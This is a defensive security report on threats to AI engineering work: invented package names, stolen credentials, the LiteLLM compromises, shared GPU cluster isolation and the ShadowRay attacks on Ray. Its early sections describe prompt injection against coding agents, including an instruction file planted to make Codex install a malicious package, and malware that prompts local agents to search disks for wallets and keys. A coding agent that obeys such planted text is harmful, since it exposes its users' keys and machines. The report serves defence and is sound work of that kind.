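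Language models also invent package names. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code and found that 19.7% of the packages the models recommended did not exist. The rate was about 5% for commercial models and 22% for open ones. Current models may well do better than these older ones. Trying to install an invented package usually produces only an error, but an intruder can register a name that models often invent. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated some of the prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names came back every time, so an intruder could predict them. A release-age delay protects against such a package only while it is new.

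Text can mislead an agent as well. If a README says to install a package, an agent may treat that as part of its task, where a person would see a suggestion. Security researchers call this prompt injection when someone plants the text on purpose. The anoni.net community's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes an instruction file, found in a Downloads folder, that was written to make Codex install a malicious package. The file contained no program, so a malware scanner might have missed it.

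In *"Your AI, My Shell"*, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 314 such attacks on Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and up to 84% ran malicious commands. The tests used 2025 models, so they are better evidence that the attack can work than of how often it works now. Flaws in the surrounding software add to the risk. *Agent Skills in the Wild* cites 24 catalogued flaws in AI-powered editors that let attackers misuse the editor's tools through planted text.

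Agents can also leak data with no intruder involved. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the leak affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records.

### Malware that looks for agents

Coding agents need keys to reach the models they run on, and often tokens for other services they use. They may keep these in settings files in the engineer's home folder, where any program she runs can read them. The Nx Console malware looked for Claude Code's settings file, and StepSecurity, a company that sells protection for developers' machines, thinks it may have been among the first supply-chain attacks to do so. By October, Symantec was warning that new versions of an infostealer called Aoki took keys and tokens from several coding assistants, including Claude and Gemini (Coker, 2026, *New Aoki Infostealer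 Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials*).

A stolen model API key lets an intruder run up a bill, but the harm is limited. A coding agent's settings file can be more useful to them because it may hold tokens for a company's databases or issue tracker. In Claude Code, the file can also list commands that run automatically at certain points in a session, so an intruder who can write to it can make their own command run again later, even after the engineer has removed the original malware.

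When a user approves a command in Claude Code and chooses not to be asked again, the program saves the command to a file, including any password or key typed in it. Engineers sometimes publish these files by accident. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials saved this way in 1,994 public repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). Engineers can keep a key out of the command by telling the agent to read it from a secret manager.

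Malware can also use the victim's coding agent. In the August 2025 attack on Nx's packages, the malware checked for Claude Code, Gemini's command-line tool and Amazon Q, and prompted any it found to search the disk for wallets and keys.

### Whether agents could reduce exposure

There is a decent case that agents make engineers safer. An agent can work in a container all day, which people rarely do because it is inconvenient. It can keep a record of every command it runs. It can also read all of a repository's setup scripts before running any of them, which almost no engineer does.

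Confinement is the strongest part of this case. In the same announcement that introduced `/yolo`, GitHub (2026) recommends pairing it with terminal sandboxing, which limits what the agent's commands can reach, and describes hooks that can block a command before it runs. For trying out a stranger's repository, a sandboxed agent with no keys is safer than an engineer working directly on her laptop. But the sandbox doesn't confine the editor's other extensions. Once the experiment moves to the cluster, the agent also needs a way to submit jobs, and giving it the engineer's own SSH key removes most of the benefit of confinement.

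Logs help detect an intrusion only if someone reads them. The intruder at Nx left traces in the audit log for days while no one was reading it. Malware running under an engineer's account can also usually edit a coding agent's log on her laptop. Copying the log to another machine fixes this second problem.

Inspection might catch clumsy attacks like the fake OpenAI repository, whose loader fetched a hidden command from a text-sharing site. It is less likely to catch malicious code in a dependency, because the agent won't see that code unless it downloads and reads the package before installing it. The inspected files can also contain text written to persuade the agent that they are harmless.

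An agent with automatic approval and the engineer's full credentials very likely increases exposure, while a confined agent with its own narrow credentials probably reduces it. The net effect across a company depends on how engineers set up their agents, and the company could measure it with an experiment. Engineers would work on the same unfamiliar repositories, some by hand, some with a locked-down agent and some with an agent they configure however they like. A few repositories would contain a harmless package that reports when it runs, or planted instructions to install one, and each machine would hold a decoy key that triggers an alarm when used. The group with free choice matters most because it shows how engineers set up agents in practice. The experiment should last several weeks, since an engineer who keeps the sandbox on the first day may turn it off once it blocks access to the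 GPU.

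## Credentials kept on laptops and the malware that steals them

Malicious code that gets onto an engineer's machine, whether through a package, repository, model file or extension, usually searches for credentials first, because they are small, are stored in predictable places, and can be used from any computer.

### What each credential opens

| Credential | Where it usually is | What an intruder can do with it |
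|---|---|---|
| Cloud access key | A settings folder such as `.aws` | Read training data and checkpoints in cloud storage, or start GPU servers |
| SSH key | The `.ssh` folder | Log in to the cluster as the engineer |
| GitHub token | The store used by GitHub's command-line tool | Copy private code and, with write access, change it |
| Hugging Face token | A cache folder | Download private models and, with write access, replace them |
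| Experiment-tracking key | A `.netrc` file | Read the settings and results of training runs, and any checkpoints saved with them |
| Model-provider API key | A `.env` file or environment variable | Run AI models at the company's expense |
| Browser session token | The browser's profile folder | Use any site where the engineer is signed in, such as email or the cloud provider's control panel |

How much access each credential gives depends on the account it belongs to. A cloud key may give access to a single folder of data or to all of the company's storage.

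Read access is enough to steal model weights, but write access also lets an intruder harm other people, for example by replacing a checkpoint that a colleague will load. Engineers often have write access they don't need, because a token with every permission works the first time, while a job using a narrower one may fail halfway through. Hugging Face offers read-only tokens and tokens limited to chosen repositories, which are enough for an engineer who only downloads models.

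The experiment-tracking key in the table is more useful to an intruder than it may seem. The records it opens often show which training run did best and where the job saved its checkpoint. Those records would help an intruder who has already got into a storage system find the right folder among thousands.

### How long a stolen credential works

A long-lived credential works until someone revokes it by telling the service that issued it to stop accepting it. Examples include an ordinary AWS access key and the token that GitHub's command-line tool saves when a user signs in. GitHub cancels that token automatically only after a year without use. If an engineer deletes her copy of either credential, an intruder's copy still works.

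A short-lived credential expires on its own, often after an hour. At companies that use AWS's central sign-in, an engineer signs in through her browser, and the command-line tool fetches temporary credentials as she needs them. The tool keeps a session token on disk so that she doesn't have to sign in again every hour. The session lasts eight hours by default, and an administrator can extend it to 90 days. An intruder who copies the token can fetch new credentials until the session ends, so the one-hour expiry may protect her less than it appears to.

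### How infostealers work

An infostealer runs under the engineer's account, copies files from a list of places where programs keep secrets, and reads the environment variables. Browsers encrypt saved passwords and session tokens, but a program running as the same user can often decrypt them, because the browser must be able to decrypt them whenever the engineer uses it. In 2024 Google made this decryption harder in Chrome on Windows, but infostealers adapted within a few months.

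The malware then packages what it has found and sends it to a server. The whole process may take less than a minute. The malware's operators search the stolen data for valuable accounts or sell it to other criminals who do.

The malicious LiteLLM versions of March 2026 encrypted the stolen data before sending it, and Wiz found that only the intruders had the key to decrypt it. Even a victim who had recorded all the traffic leaving her laptop couldn't have worked out which secrets were stolen. Security teams therefore tell victims to replace every credential the machine could reach.

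An intruder who steals a session token can bypass a second login factor, such as a code from a phone. The site checks the password and the code once, when the user signs in, and then gives her browser a session token. The browser sends the token with every later request as proof that she passed both checks. If an intruder copies the token into another browser, the site will usually treat him as the user. A hardware security key doesn't prevent this, because the site issues the token after the key has been checked.

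Some sites end a session if it is suddenly used from another country, or ask for the second factor again before an important change. Google has built a feature into Chrome that ties a session to a key held in the computer's hardware, so a copied token soon stops working elsewhere. The feature protects only accounts on sites that support it, and it doesn't cover the separate tokens that command-line tools store.

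### LiteLLM, October 2026

LiteLLM's second compromise of the year began with an exposed key, according to the company's account in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026). On 27 May, a configuration file was committed to one of the company's public repositories. It contained the master key to LiteLLM's own installation of its Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running coding agents. Staff quickly noticed the mistake, overwrote the commit and noted that the exposed keys needed to be revoked, but they never revoked the master key.

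Overwriting a public commit hides any key in it but doesn't make the key safe. Automated programs search new commits for keys within minutes, and GitHub often still shows an overwritten commit to anyone who has its identifier. Wang's account links to the commit in question.

On 10 October, 136 days later, an intruder used the master key to enter the agent platform. The platform's agents needed a GitHub token to propose code changes, and LiteLLM had given them the command-line token of the owner of its GitHub organisation instead of creating one with limited permissions. The intruder copied this token and gained control of every repository. GitHub normally asks an owner for the second factor again before sensitive changes, but Wang says command-line tokens skip this check.

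The intruder then added commits to internal repositories to start automated jobs that sent out the secrets stored there. The secrets included GitHub tokens belonging to two engineers who could approve changes, and tokens for several other internal systems. The intruder searched those systems mainly for keys to AI providers.

To publish malware, the intruder had to make LiteLLM's release system fetch code from a different repository. The approval rules blocked this change, so the intruder used the owner's token to turn them off. A release also normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule the same week to get fixes out faster, allowing any two engineers to release a version together. The intruder started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

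Wang points out that the owner's token could have removed the device rule anyway. But removing it would have added another conspicuous change to the audit log, and Wang believes the intruder used several identities to avoid such entries.

LiteLLM 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM noticed it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI had stopped distributing it by 13:23. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads in those roughly two hours. As in March, the number of victims is unknown.

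LiteLLM also publishes Docker images, and the infected ones stayed up until 14:20. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the `latest` label pointed to an infected image. A server set to fetch `latest` could therefore install the malware without anyone choosing the new version.

The malware in LiteLLM 1.107.0 used Python's start-up files to run whenever Python started, according to Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that the malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser passwords, tokens for AI tools, and any model-provider keys in LiteLLM's database. It also installed a background program that repeated the theft every hour and ran whatever new code the intruder supplied.

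Cornelißen adds that on cloud servers the malware also requested the server's own credentials from the provider. Training jobs often use these credentials to read data and save checkpoints, so that nobody has to store a key in the job script. They are temporary, but on AWS they typically last about six hours.

At roughly 16:10 UTC, about four and a half hours after the upload, the intruder was trying stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models each account could use. PyPI had blocked the malicious version almost three hours earlier, which prevented new infections but did not revoke the credentials already stolen.

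As of Martin's report on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from the attack. LiteLLM's later security announcements don't name a victim either. Railway, which hosts applications, disclosed a large theft of customers' keys on the day of the LiteLLM release. The release can't have caused the theft, because Railway's incident report dates the first break-in to the morning before.

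The lack of confirmed victims is weak evidence that the stolen credentials did little harm, because the damage from the March compromise took months to become public. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the March versions might have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. A few days later, TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported that data from the attack had leaked online.

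### A key valid for a year and a key valid for an hour

Suppose an engineer installs LiteLLM 1.107.0 at 11:45 UTC, the malware immediately copies her AWS credential, and the intruder tries the credential at 16:10. The table compares a key valid for a year with a credential that AWS replaces every hour while she works.

| What happens on the laptop | Year-long key at 16:10 | Hour-long credential at 16:10 |
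|---|---|---|
| The malware runs once, at 11:45 | Works | Expired by 12:45 |
| The engineer removes the malware at 14:00 but revokes nothing | Works | Expired by 14:45 |
| The malware stays and collects credentials every hour | Works | Works in about 58% of cases |
| The engineer removes the malware and revokes everything at 14:00 | Fails | Fails |

In the third row, the malware last collects a credential at 15:45, and the intruder tries it 25 minutes later. The credential had between zero and 60 minutes left when it was collected. If every value in that range is equally likely, the chance that it still works when the intruder tries it is 35/60, or 58%. An intruder who tested each credential as soon as it arrived would nearly always have a working one.

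The first two rows also apply only if the malware takes just the temporary credential. If the engineer signed in at 09:00 and the malware also copied her eight-hour session token, the intruder could use it at 16:10 to get a new credential. To get the full benefit of one-hour credentials, a company also needs to limit the session that produces them or tie it to the engineer's machine.

A much longer limit would have been enough for the master key exposed in May. A 90-day key would have expired by 25 August, more than six weeks before the intruder used it, while a year-long key would still have been valid. Expiry helps because nobody has to remember to revoke the key. An intruder who found the key on the first day could still have used it immediately.

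Zeabur, another hosting company, had a similar failure. According to *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026), Zeabur's administrator tokens never expired, and the company hadn't changed them since January 2024. It replaced its credentials after a breach in August but missed these tokens, and in October an intruder used its leaked internal credentials to break in again. Companies are likely to forget keys like these because nobody has a reason to look at a key that still works.

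### Theft of AI computing

Security companies call it LLMjacking when a thief runs AI models on someone else's account. The thief uses the models or sells access to them, and the victim gets the bill. A thief with a suitable cloud key can also start GPU servers. If a server costs $50 an hour, 20 servers running unnoticed for a 60-hour weekend would cost the victim $60,000.

TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* describes one such theft, in which intruders used AI keys taken from Railway's customers to run up roughly $740,000 in unauthorised charges. The account holder may have to pay such charges. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* reports that OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models, declined to refund the charges.

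Railway believes the intruder wanted to sell the keys to resellers for use in distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If so, the keys were valuable for more than free computing, because AI companies restrict distillation and a stolen account hides who is doing it. Railway bases its belief on its own forensic investigation and doesn't name a buyer.

Railway's first statement, *Security Disclosure* (Cooper, 2026), describes the attack as one of a series on platform companies that aimed to compromise AI providers. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*, a secondary source, reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded similar attacks, in which intruders used ARTEX, an open-source AI tool, to search internet-facing AI applications for keys. Railway, citing Wiz, says its attackers used a similar tool.

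The intruder in the LiteLLM case also seems to have been after paid access to AI models. Checking which models an AWS account can use reveals nothing about the research data or checkpoints in its storage, but a researcher's key may give access to both the models and the storage. An intruder who has tested a key for one purpose can later use it for the other, or sell it to someone who will.

### How many AI credentials leak

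There is no good count of AI credentials stolen from laptops. The best recent figures come from servers and hosting companies, where investigators have access logs.

Railway concluded from its logs that the intruder obtained and decrypted customer settings from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Heaton reports that the Zeabur intruder read around 3.2 million settings belonging to 321,810 accounts. Both figures overstate the number of AI keys taken, because the settings can also include database passwords and ordinary configuration, such as the name of a server, and many of the accounts may have had no AI key.

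In *Off Guard*, published on 9 September, Shriki (2026) reports that Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM servers that anyone could reach over the internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. Such a server usually holds an organisation's keys to several AI providers, so a single mistake can expose all of them. The figure doesn't apply to LiteLLM servers inside company networks, which the scan couldn't reach.

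The figure of 2,500 organisations linked to the March compromise is more relevant to credentials kept on laptops, because the malware ran on developers' machines. But it also ran on automated build systems, and eSecurity Planet's summary mentions hundreds of thousands of build pipelines. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many engineers lost a key, or whether those keys still worked when someone tried them.

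### Short-lived credentials and malware that stays

Malware that stays on an engineer's laptop can use whatever she can use. It can collect each new credential when she signs in, or send its own requests from the laptop. Those requests are harder to notice because they come from the expected machine at a plausible time of day.

Short-lived credentials are still worth having because many thieves collect credentials only once. The engineer may delete the malware or wipe the laptop, and the stolen data may be passed on days later. Most of the stolen credentials will soon expire. Short lifetimes also limit the damage when a key leaks through a public repository or a training log, where there is no malware to collect the next key.

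Short-lived credentials won't help if the intruder controls the system that requests them, as in the TanStack attack. On 15 November LiteLLM stopped signing its releases with a stored key and switched to keyless signing, in which each build gets a certificate that lasts only minutes. Keyless signing alone wouldn't have prevented the October attack, because the intruder used LiteLLM's real release system.

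### Hardware-bound keys

A hardware-bound key stays inside a chip in the laptop or on a USB device. The chip can use the key to answer a login request, but no program can read or copy the key. If an engineer keeps her SSH key this way, an infostealer that copies her whole `.ssh` folder gets nothing that works on another computer.

Malware on an engineer's laptop can still use the chip to log in. USB security keys make this harder because they normally require a touch for each login. But the malware could request a login just as the engineer starts her own, and she might touch the key twice without wondering why. Engineers who connect to a cluster dozens of times a day also tend to set SSH to keep one connection open and reuse it, to avoid repeated touches. Any program running under the engineer's account can then normally use that connection too.

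The other limitation of hardware keys is that they don't cover every credential. SSH and many browser logins support them, but a Hugging Face token or an experiment-tracking key is usually a piece of text that the service accepts from anyone who has it. A company could protect every login with hardware keys and still have most of the credentials in the first table stored in ordinary files.

LiteLLM's office device was a good use of hardware, because releases are rare and important enough that in-person approval is worth the small inconvenience. The protection would have been stronger if the owner's GitHub token couldn't also be used to turn off the approval requirement.

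### Narrow permissions

Narrow permissions limit what malware can do even while it is still on the machine. If LiteLLM's agents had used a token that could only propose changes to a few repositories, the intruder could not have used it to take over the organisation.

A credential meant to have narrow permissions can give broader access if any system fails to enforce them. Railway meant its build credential to allow only the work needed to finish builds, such as uploading the results, but an internal system that scheduled builds treated anyone using the credential as a trusted client. Through that system, the intruder read the records of other builds, including some customers' secrets. The credential also gave access to saved copies of source code, including Railway's main internal repository, from which the intruder learned how to go further. Railway replaced the credential ten hours after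 the intruder took it.

The same build records contained GitHub tokens that could each read only one repository, a limit GitHub itself enforced. Railway found no sign that the intruder had downloaded customers' repositories, though it doesn't credit the narrow tokens for that. A team can check the limits on its own credentials by trying each one on systems that should reject it.

Engineers resist narrow permissions that interrupt their work, and in research it is hard to predict what access they will need next week. One compromise is to give everyone a modest everyday account and grant more access for a short time on request. Suppose an engineer needs the team's best checkpoint twice a month, for an hour each time. Malware on her laptop could then read it for two hours a month instead of about 720. That is still enough time to copy a 14-gigabyte model, so for the most valuable weights it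 would be safer to let her run tests on the checkpoint from inside the cluster, with an account that can't download it.

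## Moving between users and machines on shared GPU servers

An intruder who steals an engineer's SSH key, or gets malware into one of her jobs, gains access to her account on the machines where she and her colleagues train models. Moving from one compromised account or machine to others in the same organisation is called lateral movement. How far the intruder gets depends on how well those machines keep users apart. Many research machines are set up with weak separation because the people who run them want colleagues to share their work.

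### Three ways to share GPUs

In the simplest arrangement, a laboratory buys one server with eight GPUs, gives each member an account, and lets the members agree over chat who uses which GPU. Linux file permissions keep their files separate, although older installations often let every user read everyone else's home folder. Any user can normally see the commands that others are running, including any tokens typed into them. Two or three members usually have administrator rights so that someone is available to fix the GPU driver. An intruder who takes over one of these administrator accounts can probably read everything on the server.

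A university or company cluster has many servers and a scheduler. Users connect to a login server and submit jobs, and the scheduler gives each job its own GPUs for a limited time. File permissions are still the main barrier between users, and ordinary users have no administrator rights.

*Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Fleischhacker and colleagues, 2026) describes a small shared cluster with 26 GPUs at two Austrian universities. Jobs there run directly on the server unless the user asks for a container, an arrangement the paper describes as acceptable on a "semi-trusted" research cluster. The term would suit most academic clusters, where the operators know who the users are and expect them to behave, but wouldn't make them administrators. The Austrian cluster also offers virtual machines for work that needs stronger separation.

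The tenants of a multi-tenant cloud cluster may be rival companies, so the provider has to assume that one might attack another. It typically gives each tenant separate containers or virtual machines, separate storage and its own network rules, often through Kubernetes. This lets tenants share the cluster without having to trust each other, though they all rely on the provider's software to keep them apart.

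Kubernetes's network rules can fail to cover the network that matters most for training. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) describes setting up Kubernetes on Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer in Bristol. The supercomputer's servers exchange data over a fast network that bypasses the operating system's kernel to save time, but Kubernetes's rules apply only to ordinary traffic. Without changes, containers belonging to different tenants on the same server would share access to the fast network, regardless of those rules.

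To prevent this, Watson and colleagues adopted an earlier design in which each workload's traffic carries a number, and the network switches deliver it only to a workload with the same number. The server must also control which container may use which number. They modified the driver to check a network identifier that only the host can assign, rather than a user ID, which software inside a container may be able to change. They also had to change two libraries, and they tested the system on servers set aside from the main scheduler. A company renting part of a GPU cluster could reasonably ask its provider whether the isolation covers the fast network too.

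### Shared home folders and software

On most clusters, an engineer has the same home folder on every machine, because each machine loads it over the network from a central file server. If malware in one job adds a command to the engineer's shell startup file, that command will therefore run on every machine the engineer later logs in to.

Administrator rights on a single machine can also give someone access to other people's home folders. Most clusters share folders through a protocol called NFS. In its common configuration, the file server accepts whatever user number the connecting machine sends. An ordinary user can't change her number, but an administrator can act as any user. A common safeguard blocks requests sent as the administrator, but not requests the administrator sends as another user.

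NFS can require cryptographic proof of each user's identity through a login system called Kerberos. But the proof expires, and a training job may wait two days in the queue and then run for a week. Many clusters therefore keep the simpler configuration and make sure that no ordinary user becomes an administrator on a machine that loads the folders. A laboratory loses that protection if it lets members load the same folders on their own desktops, where they are usually administrators.

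Teams also share software. A working environment for training can take a day to set up, so one person builds it in a shared folder and everyone else uses it. If the whole team can write to that folder, an intruder with any member's account can alter a package or add a `.pth` file. The intruder's code can then run under the account of the next person who starts Python in that environment. A shared cache of downloaded models carries the same risk if it holds pickle files or custom model code.

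The usual remedy is to let everyone read the shared software but allow only one maintenance account to change it. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues provide ready-made images containing PyTorch and the GPU libraries. Users add their own packages on top and save the result, so a researcher can install a package without waiting for an administrator or changing what her colleagues run.

### SSH keys and the 2020 supercomputer intrusions

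Engineers often use one SSH key for several clusters, and some copy the private key to a cluster so they can log in to another machine from there. An intruder who can read such an engineer's home folder then has the key, and the folder's SSH history may list the machines to try it on.

Agent forwarding avoids copying the key. It gives programs on the cluster access to the SSH agent on the engineer's laptop, as VS Code does for programs in a container. Anyone with administrator rights on the cluster, including an intruder, can then log in elsewhere as her while she stays connected. SSH can instead pass the connection through the first machine to the second, which is safer because the first machine cannot use the key. A separate key for each organisation also limits the damage.

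The best-known case of intruders moving between research clusters dates from spring 2020. The security team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, warned that a group was using stolen SSH credentials to move between academic centres and mine cryptocurrency on their machines. In May, ARCHER, the British national supercomputer in Edinburgh, closed to users after intruders got into its login servers. Centres in Germany and Switzerland closed in the same week. ARCHER stayed closed for more than a week, and its users had to replace their passwords and SSH keys. EGI's team said the purpose of the May attacks was unknown.

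These intrusions show that a stolen academic login could give an intruder access to machines in several countries, because researchers have accounts at several centres and each centre accepted their keys. They are weaker evidence about clusters today, because many large centres now require a second login factor, which would stop an intruder who had only a copied key.

Replacing a stolen key may not keep an intruder out, because each home folder normally contains a list of the keys accepted for that account. An intruder who has gained write access to the folder can add his own key, which will keep working after the engineer changes hers. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues keep users' public keys in the central login system. This prevents the problem only if the servers also ignore any list in the home folder.

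### Containers that give administrator rights

Docker, the most widely used container program, relies on a background service that runs with administrator rights. Anyone allowed to send commands to that service can start a container with access to every file on the server. Adding a colleague to the Docker group on a laboratory server so that she can run containers therefore makes her an administrator in practice, although the person who adds her may not realise it.

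For this reason, Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues chose Enroot over Docker for users' jobs. Enroot runs entirely under the user's own account, so a program that breaks out of the container should gain only the rights the user already had. They still use Docker to run the language models that the cluster offers as a service, but those jobs run under a single service account, which researchers don't control.

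Containers that use GPUs also depend on NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which runs partly with administrator rights on the host. Two flaws from 2024 and 2025 let a malicious image take over the host, and NVIDIA has since fixed a third.

| Flaw | Date of advisory | Toolkit versions affected | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | October 2024 | 1.16.1 and earlier | High |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | 1.17.7 and earlier | 9.0 out of 10 |
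| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | 1.19.0 and earlier | 8.5 out of 10 |

The first entry comes from CSA Singapore's government alert, *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024). *NVIDIAScape*, by the Wiz researchers who found the 2025 flaw, traces it to a privileged helper on the host that accepted settings from the container image.

The earlier advice to use only trusted images works on a laptop, where the engineer picks the image. On a shared server, however carefully she chooses hers, any other user, or an intruder with that user's account, can start a malicious image and take over the machine running her job. Wiz was most worried about cloud services that let customers run their own containers on shared GPUs. In earlier research, it had used similar flaws to reach customer data at Replicate, which hosts AI models, and at DigitalOcean, a cloud provider. Those break-ins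 show that the separation between customers could fail, but they are little evidence of how often criminals get through it.

The newest flaw is a race condition, in which an attacker tries to change something between the moment the toolkit checks it and the moment the toolkit uses it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* preliminarily rates the attack as complex but requiring only an ordinary user's rights, which an intruder with a stolen cluster account has. Red Hat lists no satisfactory workaround, so operators have to install version 1.19.1 of the toolkit. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), a copy of NVIDIA's own record, says the flaw also affects versions up to 26.3.1 of NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters.

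These updates are a recurring chore for operators. The day after Wiz published its findings in 2025, Hank Nussbacher forwarded them to a mailing list for Israeli university computing staff under the heading *Yet another Nvidia security issue* (Nussbacher, 2025). Before updating a server's GPU software, an operator normally has to kill running jobs or wait for them to finish, and a training job may have a week left to run. In the longer term, Wiz advises operators never to rely on containers alone to separate tenants, and to add a stronger barrier such as a virtual machine.

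### Notebook servers on clusters

When an engineer starts a notebook server on a cluster, anyone who can open its page and get past the login can act as her.

*The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks* (Thomas, Kandes and colleagues, 2025) describes how users at the San Diego Supercomputer Center were starting notebooks from the command line over an unencrypted connection, so someone listening on the network could steal the address and the password. Users were also careless with the address. The centre's policy therefore treats a notebook as a backdoor into the user's account.

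Jupyter requires a secret token by default, but users sometimes turn this off because the token is a nuisance to copy. That may do little harm on a laptop if Jupyter accepts only local connections, but on a shared server every other user can connect locally. An attacker who has compromised a colleague's account can then connect to the notebook and run code as its owner, without needing a password or exploiting a flaw in Jupyter.

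The San Diego staff first explained the risks to users and encouraged them to encrypt the connection themselves or send it through SSH. Both methods work but require several fiddly steps, and Thomas and colleagues found that people asked to do this "will do the easy insecure thing they've always done". The staff then built a service that gives each notebook its own encrypted web address. A user runs one command, which submits the job and prints the address. More than 60 people used it at the centre's 2020 summer school.

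The service encrypts traffic between the user's browser and the cluster but not inside the cluster. Thomas and colleagues argue, correctly, that this adds little risk because the internal network already carries users' home folders unencrypted. However, an intruder who can listen to that network could capture both the service's traffic and the home-folder data.

The other common remedy is JupyterHub, which makes users sign in before it starts a notebook for them. San Diego's policy didn't allow JupyterHub on a login server, where it would have run with administrator rights beside thousands of user accounts. On the Austrian cluster, JupyterHub starts each notebook as a Slurm job, always in a container. Both centres faced the same trade-off: a central service stops users from setting up notebooks insecurely, but an intruder who breaks into it may reach everyone.

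### Job systems that trust the network

A scheduler must verify who is submitting a job. Slurm usually relies on a secret key, held by every machine in the cluster, that programs use to authenticate the user who sent a request. Ordinary users can't read the key, but an administrator of any one machine can, and could then submit jobs as anyone. Operators reduce this risk by preventing ordinary users from gaining administrator access and by giving each cluster its own key.

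Ray relies much more on its surroundings for security. It is an open-source framework that spreads a Python program over many machines, and AI developers use it to train and serve models and to run tuning experiments. According to Ray's *Security* documentation page, anyone who can connect to its job service can run any code on the cluster. Ray doesn't isolate one job from another, and it has no access controls for individual developers. Teams that need separation are supposed to run separate Ray clusters and isolate them with other tools.

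The open-source version of Ray had no login until November 2025, as Emre Saglam of Anyscale, which maintains Ray, acknowledged when announcing one (Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*). The design made sense for a private network where every machine could be trusted, but many users put Ray on the open internet.

### ShadowRay 2.0

Oligo Security, which sells protection for running software, reported in March 2024 that attackers were taking over Ray clusters this way in a campaign it named ShadowRay. The official catalogue of software flaws lists the missing login as CVE-2023-48022. Ray's developers dispute that it is a flaw, because Ray's job service is meant to run code. They did not issue a fix.

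*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, November 2025) describes a larger campaign by a different group. The attackers looked for Ray servers that accepted jobs from strangers and submitted a job to each one they found. The job used Ray to list the cluster's working machines and run the attackers' program on each one. The attackers didn't need a stolen password to move from the first machine to the others, because Ray normally starts programs on other machines.

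Most of those programs mined cryptocurrency. The attackers used only about 60% of the processors so that the owners wouldn't notice, and they hid their GPU use from Ray's own monitoring page. They also added their own SSH keys, so closing the job service afterwards would not have shut them out. Some infected clusters then searched the internet for more victims.

Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers visible on the internet, using data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. They say that "a portion" were vulnerable or already compromised, but not how large a portion. Some were decoys that researchers had set up to attract attackers. The number of real victims is unknown, and some accounts wrongly describe all the servers as compromised.

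One compromised cluster had more than 1,000 machines, which Lumelsky and Elbaz valued at $3 million to $4 million a year, or no more than about 46 cents per machine per hour. They put the price of renting a single A100, a GPU widely used for training, at $3 to $4 an hour, so few of these machines can have had one. The biggest number in the report therefore almost certainly doesn't refer to a large training cluster, though other victims did have A100s.

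The evidence that attackers stole models is also limited. Lumelsky and Elbaz found that the attackers had taken database passwords. They also found model files on some of the machines and, on one server, a shared network folder with a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. They wrote that attackers "could steal" such files. Their report supports the claim that attackers had access to the models, but it doesn't document that anyone copied them. Wiz's shorter summary of the campaign nevertheless lists models and datasets among the things the attackers took.

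A job on that one server could read years of the company's work because the server had network access to the archive folder, which was stored elsewhere.

### A later flaw in Ray, and a login

The ShadowRay attackers came in from the open internet, so a firewall would have stopped them. A different flaw, CVE-2025-62593, let attackers get around a firewall. If an engineer running Ray on her own machine used Firefox or Safari to visit a malicious web page, or a page showing a malicious advertisement, the page could submit a job to Ray through her browser. Ray was supposed to refuse requests from browsers, but it recognised them by a label that web pages in Firefox and Safari could change. NVD's *CVE-2025-62593 Detail* lists a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

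According to the Ray project's advisory, copied in OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), an attacker could also exploit the flaw through the engineer's browser to reach Ray servers elsewhere on a private company network. This would take an intruder from a workstation to a cluster without any stolen credential. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, describes the flaw as a danger to local development and doesn't mention this route. He does warn that every machine inside the network boundary is in effect authorised to submit work, which the route depends on.

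Ray's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025. On 17 August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws and gave federal agencies three days to act. As The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* notes, CISA doesn't publish details of the attacks. It is therefore unclear whether anyone used the flaw to get into a cluster or only onto laptops.

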